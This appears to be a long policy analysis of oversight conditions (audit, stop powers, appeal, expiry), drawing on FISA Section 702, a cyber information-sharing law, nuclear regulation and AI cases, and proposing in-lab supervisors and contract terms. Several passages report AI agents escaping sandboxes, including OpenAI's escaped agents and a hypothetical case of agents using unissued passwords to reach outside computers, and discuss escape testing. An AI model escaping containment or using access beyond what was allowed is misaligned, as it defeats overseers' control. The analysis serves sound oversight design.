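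When a foreign target emails an American, the agencies collect both sides of the exchange. The FBI can then search without a warrant for that American's name or phone number in the data it receives. Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists improper searches for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

The government has published yearly counts since 2021, but it has changed how it counts. At first it counted every search, so looking up the same number 15 times added 15 to the total. The newer method counts each search term once.

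| Year to 30 November | Original count | Count of unique terms | Problem with the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | up to 3.4 million | about 2.96 million | about 1.9 million terms concerned possible victims of foreign hacking |
| 2022 | about 204,000 | 119,383 | |
| 2023 | | 57,094 | |
| 2024 | | 5,518 | omits searches made with a filtering tool |
| 2025 | | 7,413 | omits some filtered searches |

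Changing the counting method alone lowered the 2022 figure by about 42%, so comparing 204,000 searches in 2022 with 57,094 terms in 2023 exaggerates the fall. Other counting rules inflate the figures. For example, if agents run 50 terms together and one of them relates to an American, the FBI counts all 50.

The searches that the FBI left uncounted are a more serious problem. In August 2024 the Justice Department learned that FBI agents could use a filter to pick out the people in contact with a foreign target and read their messages. The FBI did not treat this as searching, so it did not count these uses or apply the new approval rules to them. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* reports that the department took months to decide whether they were searches, and that the FBI disabled the tool only in early 2025. The Brennan Center, citing press reports, says that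 a classified court opinion of March 2026 found that the FBI was using a similar tool and that the NSA and CIA were using others.

### Renewal, audits or new rules

Three safeguards may have contributed to this large fall. The approaching renewal gave the FBI a reason to behave well, audits exposed its violations, and Congress wrote new rules in 2024. The timing of the fall helps to separate their effects.

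About 96% of the drop between 2021 and 2024 came in the first year, long before the 2024 law. Part of it came from the end of the large hacking investigation. Without that investigation's 1.9 million terms, the original count for 2021 would have been roughly 1.5 million, so the fall to 204,000 was still about 86%. The FBI had also changed its computer systems so that agents had to choose to include Section 702 data, whereas before they had to choose to exclude it. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) traces the reforms of 2021 and 2022 to court orders and instructions from the Justice Department's leaders. Section 702 was not due to expire until the end of 2023. Audits and the court therefore deserve more credit for this first fall than the expiry date, although officials knew the debate was coming.

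The 2024 rules can't explain all of the next large fall either. Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American, and the Justice Department to audit every one within 180 days. These rules became law on 20 April 2024, almost five months into the counting year. If the FBI had kept up its 2023 pace until then, it would have used about 22,000 search terms, but it reported 5,518 for the whole year. Unless agents had moved most of their searching to the uncounted tool, the FBI must have cut back sharply before the law took effect.

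Two other changes fit that timing. In 2023 the FBI introduced escalating penalties for agents who repeatedly broke the search rules. Congress extended the renewal deadline from December to April and argued over renewal all winter, and the House came within one vote of requiring a warrant. The FBI could have lost its access if a scandal had broken then. The yearly totals can't show which change mattered more, but monthly counts might help.

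Searches rose by 34% in 2025, after the renewal, but stayed far below the 2023 level. The FBI did not explain the increase to Congress, according to The Record. More data doesn't explain it, since the share of targets whose data the FBI receives fell to 3.02%, or roughly 10,600 targets, slightly fewer than the year before. If the expiry date were the main influence on searches, they should have rebounded more fully after the renewal. That the counts stayed low suggests the new approvals and audits had some lasting effect, if there were not too many uncounted searches.

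The decline in searches is not necessarily an improvement. Several officials told the inspector general that agents might now be avoiding searches they ought to run, and so missing threats. Some described "audit fatigue" and a fear of discipline. A threat overlooked for this reason would be a missed stop caused by rules meant to prevent abuse. The inspector general did not investigate why searches declined, so nobody has established how much of the decline came from eliminating bad searches and how much from discouraging good ones.

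The evidence on compliance is encouraging but incomplete. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, reports a 98.9% compliance rate for the searches that the FBI identified and the Justice Department reviewed. That rate can't include searches the FBI failed to identify. The inspector general found that violations had fallen substantially but, with only one year of evidence under the new law, would not conclude that the problem was over. The FBI's audit office had more than a dozen vacancies, and in 2025 the bureau moved to downgrade the office and eliminate its director's post.

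### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, or PCLOB, is an independent federal agency whose members can examine classified surveillance programmes. In 2023 three of its five members recommended that searches for Americans' messages require a judge's approval. President Trump removed those three in January 2025, which left the board without a quorum. Two of them sued and won in a trial court that May, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold.

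The board still published a report on Section 702 in 2026. It found that requiring approval in advance had helped reduce violations and that the FBI's auditing had become more thorough. These findings broadly match the inspector general's. But the members who had argued that internal approval was not enough were no longer on the board to contest the findings while Congress was deciding whether to require a warrant.

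### The lapse of June 2026

The 2024 law extended Section 702 for two years, to 20 April 2026. Trump wanted it renewed without new restrictions, while members of both parties wanted a warrant rule. After an overnight stand-off, Congress extended Section 702 by ten days (Guariglia, 2026, *Keep Pushing*). A second extension moved the expiry date to 12 June.

The argument then spread to who would run the intelligence agencies. Trump chose Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance agency, and Democrats opposed extending the law while he might take the job, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). The Brennan Center pointed out that House leaders had failed twice to pass a renewal before the choice was announced, and that seven Republicans joined Democrats to block the Senate's bill in June. The House rejected an extension on 11 June, and Section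 702 lapsed the next day, for the first time since 2008.

Collection continued because the surveillance court had approved a new certification in March, a month before the original expiry date. Congress had allowed existing orders to run until their own end dates, in this case about 17 March 2027. The companies must still comply and are still legally protected. Some lawmakers feared that providers would stop cooperating and sue, but *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) found that people on all sides expected such challenges to fail. One reason is the court's 2008 decision on Yahoo's directives.

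This overlap makes expiry less of a threat to the agencies, since they can renew their certification shortly before a deadline and continue surveillance for almost a year after it. It also weakens the government's best argument for a hurried renewal. In *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*, the Brennan Center accused the programme's supporters of trying to make members of Congress accept a bill without reforms by claiming that surveillance would "go dark". An overlap gives lawmakers time to bargain without stopping the programme, though it also lets them put off a decision.

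The June repeal also ended some protections for Americans. It covered all of the act's Title VII, including sections that required the government to get an individual court order, based on probable cause, before targeting Americans abroad. Existing orders could continue, but those under one of these sections last at most 90 days. The power to collect foreigners' messages could therefore outlast some of the court protection for Americans overseas. Before 2008, the attorney general had approved much of the surveillance of Americans overseas without a court.

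Days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators had also urged the administration to prepare an executive order to fill any gap "if necessary". If a president can replace an expired power by executive order, the surveillance may continue after Congress's rules for it have expired.

In November, the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, both Democrats, were pushing to restore it before the new Congress arrived in January (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate and vote. The matter was still unsettled on 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and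 the warrant dispute* (2026).

### An expiry that few people wanted

Unlike Section 702, which compels companies to cooperate, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily warn the government and one another about hackers. A bank that shares the details of an attack is protected from antitrust claims, public-records requests and some lawsuits. The White House and major business groups want a long renewal.

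The act nevertheless lapsed on 30 September 2025, when Congress failed to fund the government. The bill that ended the shutdown six weeks later revived it until the end of January 2026. Congress later extended it to 30 September, and then to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses, while *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) mentions "a handful". A spending bill introduced in the House on 8 December would extend the act again.

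The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he will accept a long renewal only if it includes a provision on speech. He may have good reasons for wanting it, but the dispute is not about whether companies should be able to share warnings. The expiry date gave him bargaining power he would not have had over a permanent law. The 2025 lapse also began with a wider fight over government spending, which had even less to do with cybersecurity.

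It is unclear how much harm the lapses did. Industry groups and federal officials predicted that companies would share less, but no measurement of sharing during the lapses appears to be public. A before-and-after comparison could be misleading. The Homeland Security Department's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators passing through the department's automated sharing system fell by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, when the act was fully in force. Companies may also have kept sharing in late 2025 because they expected Congress to restore their protection. A better study would compare companies that relied heavily on the act with companies that had separate contracts covering the same exchanges.

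Repeated short extensions increase the risk that the act will lapse. Congress faced four expiry dates for it in less than 15 months. If Congress had an 80% chance of meeting each deadline, its chance of meeting all four would be 41%. Short extensions also make it harder for companies to justify spending on a sharing system whose legal protection might end within weeks. Business groups want a ten-year renewal attached to the defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

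### Choices in an expiry clause

The two laws show how much depends on the details around the date.

| | Section 702 | Information-sharing act |
|---|---|---|
| After expiry | existing orders continue, in 2026 for about nine months | new sharing loses protection at once, but past sharing keeps it |
| Who bears the cost of a lapse | agencies eventually, and Americans abroad who lose court protection | companies and the people whose systems they defend |
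| Evidence available for the vote | search counts and an inspector general's report, but not the latest court opinion | no public measure of what the lapse did |
| Unrelated dispute | the choice of an intelligence chief | a speech provision and government funding |

An expiry clause should end a power without ending the safeguards attached to it. Congress could have let the authority to issue new directives expire while still requiring court approval for surveillance of Americans abroad. It also makes sense for audit duties to outlast the power, because inspectors may still need to examine what officials did under it.

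How long an arrangement can continue after its law expires should depend on what it does. A programme that companies and agencies rely on needs time to wind down, but a fixed limit of, say, 90 days would stop officials from renewing an order just before the deadline to keep the programme running for another year. For a protective arrangement such as information sharing, a longer automatic extension is safer, because a lapse could leave companies more exposed to hackers without restraining anyone.

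Lawmakers also need the evidence before they vote. The 2024 law gives officials 180 days to review important surveillance court opinions for release, but the March 2026 opinion came only about a month before the April deadline. On 30 April, two senators asked for the opinion to be released within 15 days, but the court order was still unpublished in early December. An expiry clause could require an audit and a redacted court opinion several months before the vote, and allow only a short extension if officials are late.

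The harder question is whether to require a separate vote. A separate bill makes lawmakers address the power itself, but a few opponents can block it, as Paul has done with the information-sharing act. Attaching renewal to the defence bill makes it more likely to pass but reduces scrutiny. A guaranteed vote by a set date, with time for a limited number of relevant amendments, would address both problems better than either current route, though Congress can always change its own procedures.

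## What the cases share, where they differ, and what a contract would have to say

Foreign-intelligence surveillance is the only one of the nine cases in which people used all four conditions, but the FBI's improper searches continued for years after a court ruled against them. The table marks a condition "used" if someone exercised it in the events described, "on paper" if it existed but nobody exercised it, and "absent" if it didn't exist. Times are measured from the error or its first clear sign. Nuclear power has two rows because the same powers led to different outcomes.

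| Case | Audit | Stop | Appeal | Expiry | Stress | Outcome | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and Anthropic | absent | used | used | absent | war, billions in revenue | court lifted the wide ban, military exclusion stands | 27 days for the ban |
| June letter on Fable and Mythos | absent | used | absent | absent | security alarm, lost sales | Commerce restored access after concessions | 18 days |
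| Testing before release (GPT-5.6) | absent | absent | absent | on paper | launch at stake, rival's models offline | OpenAI delayed its release | unclear if there was an error |
| White House Accord | absent | absent | absent | absent | race between companies | audits promised | not yet tested |
| OpenAI's escaped agents | absent | used, by OpenAI | absent | absent | valuable research | OpenAI stopped the tests after the break-in | almost two months |
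| EU AI Act | used | on paper | on paper | absent | US trade threats | questions sent, no known order | not yet tested |
| TikTok's draft | on paper | on paper | on paper | absent | fear of Chinese influence | officials refused it | never in force |
| Peach Bottom | used | used | on paper | absent | lost electricity sales | NRC closed the plant | 27 months from INPO's warning, 7 days from the tip |
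| Davis-Besse | used | on paper | on paper | absent | lost electricity sales | agreed delay | 47 days past the deadline |
| Section 702 | used | used | used | used | secrecy, fear of missing threats | far fewer searches for Americans | about four years from the 2018 ruling |

Some of these marks are debatable. Anthropic could have challenged the June letter on constitutional grounds, and a customer did sue, so "on paper" would also be a fair mark for appeal. The accord's audits count as absent because nobody can enforce them.

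Rost (2026) faced similar difficulties in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which rates six AI governance arrangements on the same six questions using a four-point scale. He warned that another analyst could reasonably rate borderline cases differently. He also could not tell whether the weakest arrangements were weak because of their design or because the AI had advanced beyond its overseers' ability to oversee it. The nine cases here share the second problem, since the arrangements with the most conditions are also mostly the oldest and oversee the best-understood technology.

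### Comparing the cases on each condition

Someone noticed early signs of trouble at OpenAI, at Peach Bottom and in the FBI's searches. Audit rights had more effect on where that information went than on whether anyone noticed the trouble. At OpenAI the May sighting apparently never reached the people in charge of security, while Justice Department reviewers took the FBI's violations to a court and to Congress. INPO's warnings reached Philadelphia Electric's chief executive, but he could ignore them, so reporting problems upwards helps only if the reports reach someone who will act.

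The two nuclear plants are the best comparison for stop powers because the regulator, the law and the industry were the same. The NRC issued the order for one plant and bargained over the order for the other. By contrast, officials got OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 even though they had no stop power designed for the purpose.

A stop power held by the supplier has done less well. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the safety mechanisms on its military models, while Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling makes OpenAI's position riskier, because Judge Katsas accepted the department's fear that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court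 says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The closest comparison for appeal is between Anthropic's two disputes with the government. Going to court was no faster than negotiating, but it let the company avoid concessions.

Expiry has the least evidence behind it. It has been properly tested only in Section 702, and most of the fall in searches there came too early for the expiry date to explain it. An expiry date might have helped most in the Pentagon case, where the department offered to reconsider its decision in March and did not answer until June. With a 60-day limit, the exclusion would have ended in early May unless officials had justified it again.

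### Right, capacity and will

A condition can fail in three ways. The person concerned may have no right to act, may have the right but lack the means, or may have both and choose not to act.

Britain's AI Security Institute has skilled testers but no right to demand a model or block its release, which is why Rost rates its power to correct AI systems as "failing". TikTok's draft agreement gave Oracle a broad right to inspect the code, but officials doubted that Oracle could do the work. The NRC had the right and the means to close the Davis-Besse nuclear plant on time, but did not.

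Military AI contracts often require the supplier to retain no data, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, so the supplier has nothing to audit after a suspected misuse. A draft federal purchasing clause discussed by Lawfare would define "Government Data" to include logs and metadata from government use, except for purely technical data. An agency could then own the evidence that it had broken the contract's terms.

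Legal uncertainty can also make a company less willing to act. *Mass surveillance red lines and a crazy weekend*, a post about OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, points out that a company that ends a contract and then loses in court could owe very large damages. Suppose OpenAI were 80% sure that the Pentagon had broken the terms, and that a wrongful exit would cost $500 million. Leaving would have an expected cost of $100 million, plus the lost business. A clearer contract would increase OpenAI's confidence, but classified evidence might keep it low however clear the terms were.

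### How the conditions depend on one another

A stop power without an audit right or an appeal lets its holder act quickly on poor evidence. Anthropic said on the evening of the June letter that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass. Chamberlain Hrdlicka, a law firm, noted that the order took effect without a litigation window or an administrative process. Anthropic still said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a statutory process based on technical facts.

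Suppose officials stop ten models and are right about three. If each wrongful stop lasts 18 days, the other seven models are stopped for a total of 126 days. A review that ended every wrongful stop within five days would cut this to at most 35 days and leave the three correct stops in place. No real review would be so accurate, but even a fallible one could greatly reduce the time lost to wrongful stops when officials act on early warnings.

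The reverse combination, an audit right without a stop power, left Peach Bottom running for more than two years. A party that appeals also needs access to the evidence. Yahoo lost when the government held key facts, while the unnamed provider won on facts about its own service. An expiry date is of limited use to lawmakers who cannot see how officials have used the power, as in the 2026 votes on Section 702.

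The four conditions therefore seem to work better together, though the cases don't show that all four are always needed. Officials with only audit rights and stop powers would probably order more false stops, which appeal and expiry could shorten.

### Apparent counterexamples

In a few cases, people corrected a possible error even though some or all of the conditions were missing. Whether these cases count against the need for the conditions depends on the test set out at the start, especially on whether something else served the same purpose as the missing conditions.

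Within about three days of announcing its Pentagon agreement, OpenAI added language against domestic surveillance. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) attributes the change to public backlash, including a letter signed by hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees and a user boycott. According to the paper, no formal review prompted the change, so publicity and the loss of customers served as substitutes for one. It is unclear how much the new wording corrected, because it bars only "intentional" surveillance, which might not cover information about Americans that the system produces as a by-product of another task.

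The same substitutes failed at Google. According to Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind*, more than 250 Google DeepMind employees signed a petition asking the company's chief scientist to fight an unrestricted Pentagon deal. Google signed anyway and did not announce the deal internally. Publicity can check a deal only if people learn the terms while they can still change them.

**The June letter.** Commerce's reversal is the best evidence in the nine cases that appeal and expiry are unnecessary. Outside pressure helped, but Anthropic's technical fix might have been enough without it. However, this is only one success, by an unusually important company. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that some European lawmakers drew a different lesson, describing Washington's ability to shut off access as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure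 its own AI.

In the September pause case, OpenAI's own monitoring caught the escape, but the publicity after July may have prompted the response. OpenAI also chose to publish the case, so it fails the requirement that cases not be selected for their good outcomes.

A customer with a faulty model can switch to a rival supplier, but that option can also weaken the position of a supplier that refuses the customer's terms. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted terms like those Anthropic refused. The Pentagon therefore had less to lose by excluding Anthropic, and less reason to reconsider.

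None of these is a clear counterexample to the four conditions, but that is weak support for them. The nine cases are not a random sample, and outsiders can study them only because something made them public, such as Anthropic's lawsuit, a reactor's near-failure, or Hugging Face's report of a break-in. When a company fixes a fault quietly, it usually leaves no public record.

The table can't support an estimate of how often any of these arrangements works, because the cases that become public may not be representative. Suppose an arrangement corrects 180 of 200 serious errors, and 5% of the corrections and half of the failures become public. Outsiders would see nine corrections and ten failures and think the arrangement worked less than half the time, when it actually worked 90% of the time. Undetected errors and companies publicising their successes have the opposite effect, and the size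 of these biases is unknown.

### A supervisor inside the laboratory

*Who Can Say No?*, the October 2026 paper by Rosenbacke and colleagues, proposes three stages for producing better records and then giving an outsider power to act on them. Laboratories would first publish who can stop their work, then sign a contract that gives a supervisor the power to stop it, and finally come under a law that makes the arrangement last.

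In the first stage, each laboratory would report how many decisions it recorded, how many were challenged, how many changed after a challenge, and how many it stopped. According to the paper, the number changed after a challenge is the most informative, because frequent stops could mean either vigilant supervision or careless earlier work. The laboratory would also publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a predefined review. If reviews keep falling behind development, the laboratory is accumulating unresolved questions about each model while it builds the next.

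The contract would put a supervisory team inside each laboratory, with the same access as employees. The team could stop three things:

- a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- the release of a model above a stated level of capability
- the operation of autonomous agents outside a sandbox, meaning a closed test environment

A supervisor with a concern would take it first to a named senior person at the laboratory, then to its board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person holding the stop power would not report to the chief executive. All participating laboratories would contribute to a common fund that pays the supervisors, so no laboratory would pay its own supervisor directly. The stop powers would take effect only once a set number of laboratories had signed, so that the first to sign would not put itself at a disadvantage.

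The list of stops fits the known cases fairly well. The third stop would have covered OpenAI's agents in July if the supervisor had seen the June alert. The second could have covered Fable, and a supervisor who already had access to the model might have found out within days whether the bypass exposed anything dangerous.

The independent body is less fully worked out. It would have five to seven members serving three-year terms, with no seat for the laboratories it judges. No contributor could supply more than 20% of its budget, so it would need at least five contributors, and if only three laboratories joined, investors would have to provide at least 40%. Under the paper's proposal, only this body could extend an emergency stop. Yet the body as outlined reads laboratories' published answers and does not inspect models or certify safety. Members who have never examined a model would be poorly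 placed to decide within days whether it should stay switched off. They would need their own technical staff or a separate panel.

The outline's expiry rule would dissolve the body if no laboratory or fund had taken part after two years. That would keep a body with no participants from giving false reassurance, but laboratories that disliked the idea could end it by not taking part. Three of the paper's authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, which gives them an interest in the proposal's success.

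### A review body for government contracts

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026, addressed a narrower problem, the sale of AI to the military, intelligence agencies and police. His *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, published on the Alignment Forum, requires a person to exercise real control over each decision to use force. It also bars agencies from using the company's AI to profile people who are not already specific subjects of investigation.

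A seven-member review body would check contracts against these standards. Four members would come from AI research, two from teams that work on government sales or deployment, and one from outside AI research and engineering. The body would have ten business days to review a sensitive contract and could extend this once by ten more. If it issued no finding in that time, the sale could go ahead. This deadline protects the sales team from indefinite delay, but as with TikTok's draft, an overworked reviewer could approve a contract by default.

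The body could not block a contract. If it found a violation, the chief scientist or chief executive could proceed after explaining why in writing, and an annual report to the company's AI employees would include how often this had happened. Any six members, or five if force was involved, could send the matter to a board committee. The body's only real veto would be over changes to the monitoring and suspension systems that the rest of its oversight depends on.

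Two or three members would hold security clearances, examine classified details and give the others an unclassified summary. A majority could ask a second cleared reviewer to check the summary. The company would keep the technical ability to suspend a customer within 72 hours, but executives would decide whether to use it. For isolated networks that it could not monitor, the company would supply only specialised models for tasks such as translation, under licences that expired after 12 months.

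Turner also tried to make the body hard to abolish quietly. Dissolving it, cutting its budget or restricting its access would require 30 days' notice to AI employees, and a notice of dissolution would have to disclose any unresolved violations. Notice gives employees time to object or resign, but no way to prevent the change.

The proposal has already failed its first test. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner recounts that he sent it to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior employees reviewed it, the senior staff never replied, and Google signed the Pentagon deal a few weeks later. Turner had wanted Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to head the body, but Dean has since left the company, according to an August update to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). The framework would then pass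 the chief scientist's authority to the body's chair, but a new chief executive could still close the body with 30 days' notice.

The body also differs from an outside auditor. Most of its members would be employees, the chief scientist could remove any member with a written explanation, and the company's lawyers would control whether courts could see its findings. It might improve decisions at a company whose leaders wanted to know about violations, but it would give the public and the people targeted no right to see anything.

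### Withdrawal, capture and the limits of contracts

A contract binds only its signatories, and they can usually leave. Even treaties have this weakness. Rost notes that countries can withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003. Rosenbacke and colleagues want funders, insurers and cloud providers to make supervision a condition of doing business, so that a laboratory that left would lose more than its reputation. But those firms also profit from fast AI development, and a laboratory with rich investors could replace them.

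Capture, in which supervisors come to serve the people they supervise, is harder to detect because the arrangement still looks intact. The laboratory might word the list of grounds for a stop so that nothing ever qualifies, or the supervisor might hope to work for the laboratory later. *Who Can Say No?* suggests asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays their pension. The random assignment and central payment that worked in Gujarat would help with both, if there were enough qualified people to choose from.

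Tillipman, who studies government purchasing at George Washington University, argues more broadly that private bargaining between officials and suppliers can't provide the public debate and durability that rules on surveillance and lethal force need. Contracts are also poor at preventing harm, because by the time a contractor wins a dispute or ends the contract, the forbidden use has already happened. And in wartime the government might not let the supplier leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

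These are good reasons to want legislation. Meanwhile, agencies keep signing contracts. "Other transaction" agreements let the parties write their own dispute rules, so they could agree to better terms now.

### One dispute under a better contract

Suppose a defence agency pays a company $73 million a year for AI agents that plan the movement of supplies. The contract gives the main stop power to a supervisor with security clearance, who is drawn at random from an approved list and paid from a fund to which both sides contribute. Neither side holds the power itself, because the company's use of it might look like sabotage and the agency might use it to punish the company.

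| Term | What the contract says |
|---|---|
| Access | supervisor sees the logs and the exact model version within 3 days; an independent custodian keeps logs for 180 days |
| Interim stop | 10 days, limited to the disputed function; one extension of 10 days |
| Cleared review | three reviewers decide by day 8 and give both sides an unclassified summary |
| Appeal | filed within 3 days of the decision, decided by different reviewers within 5 more |
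| Restart | no escapes in 300 staged attempts; one retest allowed |
| Payment | agency keeps paying during a stop; company refunds the money if its model was at fault |
| Expiry | contract ends after 24 months; audit report due in month 20; access to logs continues for 12 months after the end |

On day 0, monitoring software reports that agents reached outside computers 14 times using passwords nobody had given them. The company blames the agency's network settings, and the agency blames the model. The supervisor stops the agents' network access, which accounts for a quarter of the fee, and leaves the planning tools running.

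Stopping the agents before anyone knows the cause of a problem is reasonable if leaving a faulty agent running would do much more harm than stopping the agents needlessly. If a day with a faulty agent does ten times as much harm as a day of needless interruption, the supervisor should stop the agents whenever the chance of a fault is above one in eleven, or about 9%. The supervisor should let them resume once new evidence brings the chance below that threshold.

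The supervisor receives the logs and the model on day 2. On day 8 the reviewers report that the agency's settings explain 11 of the alerts but not the other three. They extend the stop to day 20 and tell the company to retrain the whole model. The company appeals on day 10. On day 13 a second group of reviewers keeps the stop in place but cancels the retraining order, because a filter on the agents' use of passwords should be enough. The appeal therefore corrects an excessive demand without putting a faulty agent back online.

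The filter passes the restart test on day 16 and the stop ends. A model that escaped in 1% of attempts would have had only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 attempts without an escape. The contract allows a retest because a good model can also fail. One that escaped once in 1,000 attempts would fail about 26% of the time. The retest raises the good model's chance of passing from 74% to 93%, but it also raises the bad model's from 5% to almost 10%.

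The company refunds $800,000 for the 16 days. If the reviewers had blamed only the agency, the agency would have paid for the interruption. If the filter had failed, the agency would have had to choose by day 20 between restoring network access and ending that part of the contract. Under the ordinary procedure for contract disputes, the contracting officer might not yet have made a first decision.

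The contract would be much less effective in a dispute over something more valuable. Suppose the company has deposited half a year's fees, $36.5 million, and forfeits the money if it withdraws during a dispute. The company would be foolish to give up the deposit to avoid an $800,000 refund. But if a stop threatened a training run worth $1 billion, the deposit would be small compared with what the company could lose by staying, and no government customer could expect a supplier to deposit $1 billion.

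The government could also evade the contract. The agency could end the agreement for its own convenience, or the Pentagon could designate the company a supply chain risk. The Commerce Department would not be a party to the contract, so it could send a letter like the one in June on the same day that the reviewers cleared the model. The agency could promise in the contract not to treat an ordinary dispute as a security threat, and a court might take that promise into account. Only Congress could require other departments to respect the reviewers' decision or to give the company an equally fast appeal.
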